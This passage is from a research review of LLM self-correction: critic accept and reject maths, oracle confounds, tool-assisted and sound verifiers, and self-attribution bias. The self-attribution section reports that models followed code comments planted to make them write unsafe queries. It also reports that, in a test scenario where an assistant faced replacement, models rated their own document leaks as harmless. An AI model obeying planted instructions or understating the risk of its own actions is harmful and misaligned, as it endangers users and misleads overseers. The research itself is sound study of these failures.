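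Programming experiments show the same pattern. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly, while logical and algorithmic errors persisted. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming problems, and 53% of the total improvement came from the first repair attempt. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another of the model's initial programs for the same task had passed. In about 38% of the cases that were never repaired, the model produced the same wrong program ten times. That share was about 49% when the model could also read the full history of its revisions.

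Corruption rates also depend on whether a run began with correct code. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in 800 C++ programs, with only the current code in the context. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote the whole file each time and always chose the most likely token, a round broke working code 16.5% of the time and repaired broken code 4.0% of the time in runs that began with a correct program. In runs that began with an incorrect program, the figures were 7.3% and 10.1%. When the model could replace only one passage per round, both rates were higher in runs that began with correct code, at 29.3% for corruption and 6.2% for correction.

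In some of these runs, the model kept making and undoing the same change. Sometimes one version was right and the other wrong, so the outcome depended on whether the harness stopped after an odd or an even number of rounds. Wang-Lin and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the small Qwen2.5-7B, and stronger models may be less likely to report bugs that are not there. A harness can detect such a cycle with little computation by comparing each new version with the earlier ones.

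Chaining different steps raises a similar problem. Reitich had Mistral solve problems with Llama's help and then had Qwen 2.5 check and fix the results. Multiplying the rates of the two steps gave a forecast of the final success rate that, for one batch, was 12 points too high on pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem cut these errors to about 2 and 6 points.

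### Critics that only accept or reject

A critic that returns only a verdict has no correction or corruption rate, because it leaves the output as it is. Its value depends on how often it accepts right and wrong outputs. Let p be the share of the actor's proposals that are right, a the share of right proposals the critic accepts, and b the share of wrong ones it accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. Accepted proposals are then right with probability

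P(right | accepted) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If p = 0.6 and a = 0.9, then out of 1,000 proposals the critic accepts 540 of the 600 right ones. With b = 0.3 it also accepts 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted proposals are right. With b = 0.7 it accepts 280 wrong ones, so only 66% are right, barely better than the actor's 60% alone.

A critic that shares the actor's errors should have a high b. If both models have learned the same false claim, the critic will not detect the error in an answer based on it. The critic may still perform well on a test with random mistakes, because b depends on the mistakes this particular actor makes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that critics accepted more wrong answers the more the actor's solutions resembled their own.

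Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of such a critic by its "verifier gain", which is P(right | accepted) minus p. In the example it is 22 points with b = 0.3 and 6 points with b = 0.7. Written out, it is

gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The gain from filtering is positive whenever a > b, however good the actor is. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a critic that triggers revisions, where the required correction rate rises with p0. The gain shrinks as p approaches 1, and the critic's accuracy predicts it poorly. For example, a critic that approves everything from an actor that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

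The price of filtering is that some tasks end without an accepted answer. The harness can ask the actor for more proposals, which helps up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that if the harness draws N independent proposals and submits a random one of those accepted, the chance of submitting a right answer is

P(right | accepted) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = p·a + (1 − p)·b

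The second factor is the chance that the critic accepts anything at all. With b = 0.3, the success rate is 54% for one proposal, 72% for two and 81% for four, with a ceiling of 82%. With b = 0.7, it is 54%, 64% and 66%, and four proposals have practically reached the ceiling. (These figures assume that every task is equally hard for the actor.)

Adding more critics seems an obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on b, as the next table shows for p = 0.6 and a = 0.9, with critics that each decide independently:

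| False acceptance rate b | P(right \| accepted), one critic | P(right \| accepted), majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

A majority vote amplifies whatever most of the critics believe. When b = 0.7, most critics believe the wrong answers, so the vote accepts 78% of them instead of 70%. It also accepts 97% of right answers instead of 90%, but that increase is proportionally smaller. Iyengar proves that whether more votes raise or lower the ceiling depends on which proportional increase is larger. By this test, more votes lower the ceiling for real language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

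False acceptances also affect whether a loop with revisions raises the success rate. If the loop stops when the critic accepts, the actor revises only rejected outputs. In a single round, c is (1 − b) times the share of rejected wrong outputs that the revision repairs, and γ is (1 − a) times the share of rejected right outputs that it ruins. Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and the actor repairs 43% of the rejected wrong outputs and ruins half of the rejected right ones. This gives c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the rates from the beginning of the section, and raises the success rate of an actor that starts at 80% by 2 points. If b rises to 0.7 and nothing else changes, c falls to 0.13 and the loop lowers the success rate by 1.4 points, because the actor now ruins more right outputs than it repairs wrong ones.

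## Critics with and without outside information

A critic helps only if it finds something the actor missed, and it is not obvious why a model would find more by rereading its own answer. Checking might be easier than solving, or the second pass might let the model reason further. Intrinsic self-correction relies on these possible advantages alone, because the model revises its answer without outside information. A critic with external feedback also has new information, such as a search result, test output or a formal checker's decision.

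### GPT-4 with and without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" and tested the technique with three prompts. The model first answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems, and finally answered again in light of the review. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

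The loop ran under two conditions. In one, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. In the other, the harness compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as one was correct. Researchers call a source of perfect information like this answer key an oracle.

| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Up to two rounds with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
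| GPT-4, GSM8K (200 problems) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA (200) | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (1,319) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (1,221) | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

GPT-4 got 191 of the 200 maths problems right at first, 183 after one round of self-correction and 178 after two. With the oracle, it got 195 right. Earlier papers, including the one on Reflexion, had reported gains under the oracle condition, and readers could easily take those gains as evidence that models can correct themselves.

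Results with the oracle are misleading because it sets the corruption rate to zero, as the answer key did for Reflexion. The score can only rise, and the model gets another guess at each wrong answer without risking a right one. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a program that picked at random among the options not yet tried would correct half the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the oracle. Without the oracle, its score roughly halved after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to review its answer biases it towards another option.

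A weak first prompt can also make correction look better than it is. One of Self-Refine's largest gains came on a task that requires writing a text with 20 to 30 given concepts. According to Huang and colleagues, the original prompt did not make it clear that all the concepts had to appear, and the critique then pointed out the missing ones. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, the first draft covered 53.0% of the concepts, and the refined draft covered 61.1% after seven model calls. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, a single call covered 81.8%. Refining that draft lowered the coverage to 75.1%.

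### Finding an error and fixing it

When a correction fails, either the critic did not find the error or the actor could not fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Human annotators without special training marked the solutions for four of the five kinds of puzzle and agreed almost perfectly.

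These mistakes were much harder for the models to locate. GPT-4, the best of the five, correctly located the mistake or answered that there was none for 52.9% of the solutions when prompted about each step separately, and for 39.8% when prompted about the whole solution at once.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, the researchers gave it the mistake's location. The harness kept the steps before the mistake, had the model replace the mistaken step with a different one, and let it continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

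| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

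Giving the model the true location of the mistake clearly helped, but more than half the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle, so "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The method is crude, though, since it rewrites one step and the model can still go wrong in a later one. For four of the puzzles, the figures for right answers that became wrong are based on only 45 solutions, so a single solution changes the figure by about two percentage points.

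Tyen and colleagues simulated critics of varying accuracy. They found that on most puzzles, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers made wrong once the critic located mistakes correctly about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4 did so 52.9% of the time, which is below that threshold.

An error location is less useful when it comes from the model itself. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then asked each model to correct its wrong answers.

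| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with the model's own hint about the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Li calls the result an "accuracy-correction paradox", because DeepSeek-Chat had the best initial score (94%) but corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or faulty logic.

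This is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. Li also writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected three more errors with them than without them.

The experiment is more useful as evidence that detection and correction are only loosely connected. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its wrong answers but corrected 43, presumably because asking it to check each step leads it to solve the problem again. GPT-3.5 detected 137 of its 168 wrong answers, but this may not mean much, since a critic that rejected every answer would detect all 168. Li had the models revise only their wrong answers, the same selection an oracle would make, so it is unknown how often they would have changed right answers to wrong ones.

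Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, often stop midway to correct themselves. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning on each GSM8K problem. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In another 55–78%, they carried it through to a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer.

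The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. R1-8B, the smallest of the three, reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the original problems and still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all the original problems). A critic can therefore perform much better on a test with planted errors than on the errors an actor really makes.

### What a fair experiment needs

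By 2024, researchers had reported both successes and failures at self-correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed papers up to May of that year and traced much of the disagreement to how researchers set up their experiments. The survey found no reliable evidence that a model can correct its own answers in general tasks through prompting alone.

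They found exceptions in tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. If a question asks for politicians born in New York, for example, the model can check the names one at a time. Correction also worked when reliable external feedback was available, and when developers trained models on large amounts of feedback. It was unclear whether correction was better than other methods, because many papers had not compared it with a strong alternative.

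The survey includes a checklist for future experiments. Its main points are:

- The loop must not use the answer key or any other information that would be missing in real use.
- The prompt for the first answer must be as good as the researchers can make it.
- If the critic has a search engine or another tool, the actor should have it too, as far as it could use it.
- A claim that the loop beats other methods requires a comparison with strong ones at similar cost.
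- Ideally, the researchers also measure the critic directly, for instance by how often it detects an error.

In many positive results, the critic had a tool that the actor lacked, so the gain may have come from the tool rather than from the separate critic. RARR, a system from 2023, writes an answer without searching the web and then searches for evidence to correct it. If the score rises, searching helped, but searching before the first answer might have helped just as much. Running code is different, because the actor has to write a program before there is anything to run.

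Kamoi and colleagues also say that researchers who report that correction fails should use strong critique prompts and state which available tools the critic lacked. Most studies of intrinsic correction, including Huang and colleagues' study, used simple prompts, so they may underestimate how well a model can correct itself.

### Newer models without outside help

The models in the 2023 experiments are several generations old. In the broadest recent test, Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their answers to questions from GSM8K, BoolQ and Corr2Cause. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

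| Model | Test | Right at first | Right, then corrupted | Wrong, then corrected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | −1.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | +6.5 |
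| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 50 of 1,496 (3.3%) | 301 of 750 (40.1%) | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, but the larger one lost accuracy because it had few errors to correct. The reasoning models in the last three rows changed only 3–4% of their right answers to wrong ones and gained 6 to 11 points. Zhang selected these rows as examples, so they don't show how reasoning models do on average.

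The 25.5-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B is probably not typical. The model's initial score of 17.4% is very low for grade-school maths, and its successor, Llama 3.2, scored 71.8% on what seems to be the same set of 1,319 problems in Reitich's experiment. If the prompt or format spoiled the first answers, revision may have mostly corrected that problem.

Zhang also warns that the individual answers behind most of the totals are no longer available. For GSM8K, records survive for two models, and revision had almost no effect on either model's score. OLMo 3 7B got 533 problems right both before and after revising, because no revision turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 corrections and 31 corruptions, but the harness had cut off about half its reasoning at a length limit.

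The wording of the request also affects the score. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered the average score. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to change the answer added more newly wrong answers than newly right ones. A developer who tells a critic to be tough may therefore get a higher correction rate but a lower score.

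One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers, or gates, to decide from the first answer alone whether to risk revising it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered the score from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised the score from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because some gates may have been tested on questions they were trained on.

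Even where revision helps, the critique may not be the reason. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a small open model write eight solutions to each maths problem and put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction. A majority vote then decided the answer. They also ran a version in which the model corrected its rewritten solutions without a critique.

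On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the critique raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 80.4% to 81.6% (6 problems) and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 55.6% to 58.0% (12 problems). Across all five test sets, the critique added between 0 and 6.7 points, but the largest gain was only two problems on a set of 30. The models did almost as well when they reviewed their work without a critique.

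Self-correction may lower scores, as it did for every model that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023, or it may raise them. There is little evidence on the strongest models, because Zhang's panel contains no commercial frontier model and the three models in Li's experiment are old. The closest result is in the previous section, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained 1.1 points on hard multiple-choice questions.

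### Search results and program output

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave the critic tools. To check an answer to a factual question, the model writes a search query, and the harness returns a short extract from the top result. The model writes a critique based on the extract and then a new answer. For maths problems, the first answer is a short Python program, and the critic sees what happens when the program runs. The researchers also tried the same loop without tools, and with an oracle that allowed revision only of wrong answers. These are the results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with 500 questions in each of the first three tests:

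| Test | First answer | Revised without tools | Revised with tools | With tools and the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous factual questions) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
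| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

Adding search to the critic raised scores by about 7 points on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA, while letting it run the program added only 1 to 2 points. This makes sense because a search can supply a fact the model does not know, whereas a program that runs and prints 42 does not show that the answer should have been 24. On the table problems, the critic raised scores by 12 points without any tool. The worked examples in its prompt may account for some of that gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

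The comparison with the first answer is unfair for the factual questions under the survey's rule about tools, because the actor had to answer from memory. Gou and colleagues also tested an actor that could search from the start. The critic no longer helped on HotpotQA, where it lowered this actor's score from 39.1% to 37.9%. The actor without search had reached 40.3% with the critic, only slightly more than the searching actor scored alone. The critic still raised the searching actor's score from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA. Part of the TriviaQA gain only made up for a loss, however, because the actor did worse there with search than without it.

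A critic with tools can still change right answers to wrong ones. The oracle blocks exactly those changes, so the gap between the last two columns is roughly the share of questions on which the critic made one. On AmbigNQ, the gap is 7.6 points, or about 15% of the answers that were right at first. With an older model, text-davinci-003, the loop lowered the SVAMP score from 84.0% to 80.7% even though the critic could run the program.

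### Tests and formal checkers

A test suite gives the critic more information than a plain run does, because each test states the expected result. Suppose a program decides whether a refund is within the 30-day limit, and a test reports that it answered "no" for a purchase delivered 12 days ago when the right answer was "yes". The failed test shows that something is wrong, which Tyen and colleagues found models bad at noticing, and it narrows down where to look.

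Reflexion's programming agent improved on HumanEval by using tests it had written itself. Without tests, it did worse on the Rust problems than GPT-4 did in a single attempt. Huang and colleagues consider running the tests a "perfect verifier" if the problem statement includes tests that specify what the program should do.

Some problems come with a checker that really is perfect. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong solution, which means that its false acceptance rate is zero. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared sound verifiers with GPT-4 as its own critic on three kinds of problem:

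- In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. The sound verifier is a program that evaluates the expression.
- In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A short loop checks every connection.
- In planning, it must find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, such as a certain stack of blocks. A program called VAL follows the plan step by step and checks that each action is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

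For up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 received the problem along with all its earlier attempts and their critiques. When GPT-4 was also the critic, results were worse in almost every domain than without the loop, and more rounds made them worse still. This happened mainly because the critic often rejected valid solutions, which the actor then replaced. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had already reported that GPT-4 planned less well when it verified its own plans than when it used a sound verifier.

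With a sound verifier, results improved substantially in all domains. But it often made no difference whether the verifier explained the error in detail or just rejected the attempt. Stechly and colleagues then removed the critique and the history, and sent GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly until the verifier accepted a solution. This kept most or all of the gain.

If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being right, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) that at least one of 15 attempts is right. A sound verifier will recognise a correct attempt, so nobody needs to explain what was wrong with the others. If the actor never solves a problem, more attempts won't help, and only a useful critique could.

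GPT-4 could not do the checking itself, even though graph colouring is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Much of the early optimism about self-critique rested on such cases. Stechly and colleagues object that the argument from computer science, that checking is easier than solving, applies to algorithms, while a language model may be doing something closer to retrieving patterns it has seen before. The objection is weaker for newer models. On the SAT problems of Stav and colleagues, which are also hard to solve but easy to check, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved its own answers without making any correct answer wrong.

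### What the tool lets through

Most tools are not sound verifiers. A test suite covers only some inputs, so a critic that accepts any work that passes the tests will also accept errors the tests miss. Suppose the refund program should allow returns up to and including day 30 but stops at day 29. Tests for day 12 and day 45 both pass, so the critic accepts the program and the loop ends, even though the program wrongly refuses refunds on day 30.

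This puts a ceiling on the loop. If the tests never reject a right program and the actor repairs every program they do reject, the only errors left are the wrong programs that passed at the start:

highest possible success rate = 1 − (1 − p0)b

Here b is the false acceptance rate of the tests. For an actor that is right 60% of the time and tests that pass 30% of wrong programs, the ceiling is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88%. In practice the loop will stay below that, because some repairs will also be wrong and pass. Reflexion's loss on MBPP shows how far wrong acceptances can lower accuracy.

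A checker that looks only at the final answer can miss faulty reasoning. Tyen and colleagues' collection includes 300 logical-deduction solutions, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300, so at least 39 of the 45 solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. A critic with the answer key would have approved all 45. This is harmless if only the answer matters, but not if someone relies on the reasoning, for example to apply the same method to the next case.

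Even a sound verifier only guarantees that the solution fits the problem as someone wrote it down. VAL will accept a plan for moving blocks if each action is possible under the formal description. If the description omits that one block is too heavy to lift, a plan that lifts it will pass but fail in the real world.

A developer can instruct a model to review the work after the tests have run and look for problems the tests do not cover. The tests will already have caught the errors that were easiest to detect. For the remaining errors, the critic has only its own judgment unless the harness provides another source of information, such as the original requirements or a way to write and run new tests.

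## Judging work inside the conversation that produced it

A critic that relies on its own judgment may judge the same work differently depending on where the work appears in the conversation. A harness can send the same review request to the actor as a follow-up message or to the same model in a fresh context. The weights and the work are identical in both cases, so any systematic difference in the verdicts must come from the surrounding conversation.

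### How a conversation marks work as the model's own

A chat model reads a conversation as one text divided into labelled turns. System turns normally hold the developer's instructions, user turns hold requests, and assistant turns hold the model's replies. But the labels are only part of the text, and a harness can put anything under any of them. It can paste a program the model wrote into a user turn, or insert someone else's program into an assistant turn so that it looks like the model's earlier answer. The second technique is called prefilling.

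Researchers can therefore keep a piece of work fixed and change only its apparent author. A model that judges the work more favourably when it appears to be its own has a self-attribution bias. (Self-preference, where a model scores its own texts above other texts of equal quality, is a separate matter, because here there is only one text.)

### Ratings of the model's own code and actions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared three ways of asking for a rating:

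- **Same turn**: the model does the work and rates it in a single response.
- **Previous turn**: the work stands in an assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- **Fresh context**: a new conversation presents the work in a user turn, by default without naming an author.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on two coding tasks and two computer-use tasks. In the first coding task, the model wrote a patch for a bug report from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests, and then rated the patch's correctness. In the second, they planted comments in the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to do something unsafe, such as writing a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model followed these instructions, then asked it to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve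 the patch.

The first computer-use task had 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the second, an assistant facing replacement handled a simulated company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

Because SWE-bench has tests, the researchers could check how well the correctness ratings separated working patches from broken ones. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that rates at random scores about 0.5.

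| Where the patch stands | AUROC, rater's own patches | AUROC, another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | not given |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A broken patch outranked a working one in about 11 of 100 pairs when judged in the same turn, compared with about 1 of 100 when judged in a fresh context.

A bias that raised every rating equally would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it would not change the order of the ratings. Suppose two working patches are rated 8 and 9, and two broken ones 3 and 5. Adding one point to all four keeps their order. Adding four points to only the broken ones raises them to 7 and 9, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.63. As in the second case, the measured ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point,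 but the ratings still became worse at separating correct code from incorrect code.

It is unclear which model produced these figures. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison, but according to the main text, the critic was Claude Sonnet 4. If the caption is right, the table's two columns come from different raters, and only the drop within the first column isolates the effect of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues also write that they do not present same-turn results for other models' work, but one of the 0.99 figures is such a result. A score of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a critic that only reads patches, given how badly models locate errors in other tests. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

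In one setting, self-attribution made approval of the unsafe patches up to five times more likely. Every patch in this test was unsafe, so the approval rate is the false acceptance rate b. In the earlier example of a critic that only accepts or rejects, raising b fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, would lower the share of accepted proposals that are correct from 93% to 73%.

In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

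### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

In a fresh context, telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect on its rating. The average rating usually moved by less than half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The large shifts came when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. Deleting a phrase like "the code you wrote" from a follow-up question is therefore unlikely to help, and a critic in a fresh context probably does not need to be deceived about who wrote the patch.

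Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of its code. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, and they suggest that the extra text may have made the work look less like something the model had just produced.

### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

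Developers often test a critic by checking how well it tells good patches from bad ones in a fixed set. Such a test is off-policy because the critic did not write the patches. In the coding tasks, the bias mostly disappeared in off-policy tests, even when the harness inserted the patches into the critic's own turn. When each model rated every model's patches, the inflated ratings came mostly from models rating their own.

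This pattern also counts against a simpler explanation, that a follow-up question sounds less strict than a request in a new conversation. If that explained the higher ratings, ratings of other models' patches should rise as well. Some property of the model's own text also seems to matter, but we don't know which.

A merge threshold can fail if it was chosen using only patches the critic didn't write. Suppose a developer finds that broken patches in such a test set nearly always score below 7, and sets the harness to merge anything rated 7 or higher. In use, the critic rates its own patches and may give several broken ones a 7 or 8, so the harness merges them. A valid test would have to collect the actor's real outputs and present them to the critic exactly as the working harness does.

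The bias can also affect how a model judges work it did not produce. Ratings shifted in the 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, although none of the models had generated the actions. The models also rated essays they had not written. By the published ranking, three of the ten models rated these essays as less harmful when the conversation attributed the essays to them, and the other seven rated them as more harmful. Gemma 3 27B shifted the most, becoming 2.42 points harsher.

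### The self-correction blind spot

In a related experiment, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model corrects an error without being asked. It places the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished turn. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. The model replies to the answer when it is in the user's message, but when it is in the model's own turn, the model continues from there and may end the turn without adding anything.

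The errors come from three sets: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder maths solutions with real mistakes by language models. The blind spot compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

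Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the grade-school errors when they were in the user's message but from only 1.9% when they were in its own turn. Its blind spot, the share of its success lost when the errors were in its own turn, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. This is the average relative drop in success, not the share of errors the models missed.

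Adding the single word "Wait" after the error, still within the model's own turn, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. These are the mean success rates for the 14 models:

| Errors | Own turn | Own turn, then "However" | Own turn, then "Wait" | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 89.7% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Grade-school maths | 18.3% | 60.2% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
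| Harder maths | 20.0% | 43.8% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

"Wait" carries no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these mistakes. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the table doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. That rate determines whether the word would be safe to add in a loop.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the median example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which have seen many such examples, had a small blind spot or none.

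This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning did not eliminate self-attribution bias, because the two tests measure different things. A reasoning model may detect an error and change its approach while still working on a problem. In the self-attribution experiment, the model rated an action it had already completed.

The missing request is also the main reason not to apply the 64.5% figure to critics. A critic is explicitly told to judge, whereas these models were asked only implicitly, when a user showed them a wrong answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the position in the conversation, because it changes both at once.

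Most of the errors were also not the tested model's own. Tsui therefore collected mistakes that three small models (two from the Qwen family and Llama 3.1 8B) had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Judging the work inside the conversation that produced it therefore explains a small part of these models' failures. They still failed to correct most of their errors outside that conversation, probably because they often lacked the knowledge or skill to solve the problem at all.

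### Relabelling a claim

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues inserted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's reasoning and, unlike in the blind-spot test, explicitly told the agent to audit its work. In the comparison conditions, they also repeated the claim, unchanged, as a user message, as tool output or in a system message marked as memory. A judge model then checked whether the agent explicitly named the claim as wrong.

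They ran 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each, using only problems on which the agent had failed to correct the claim before the audit request. These are six of the combinations:

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
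| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
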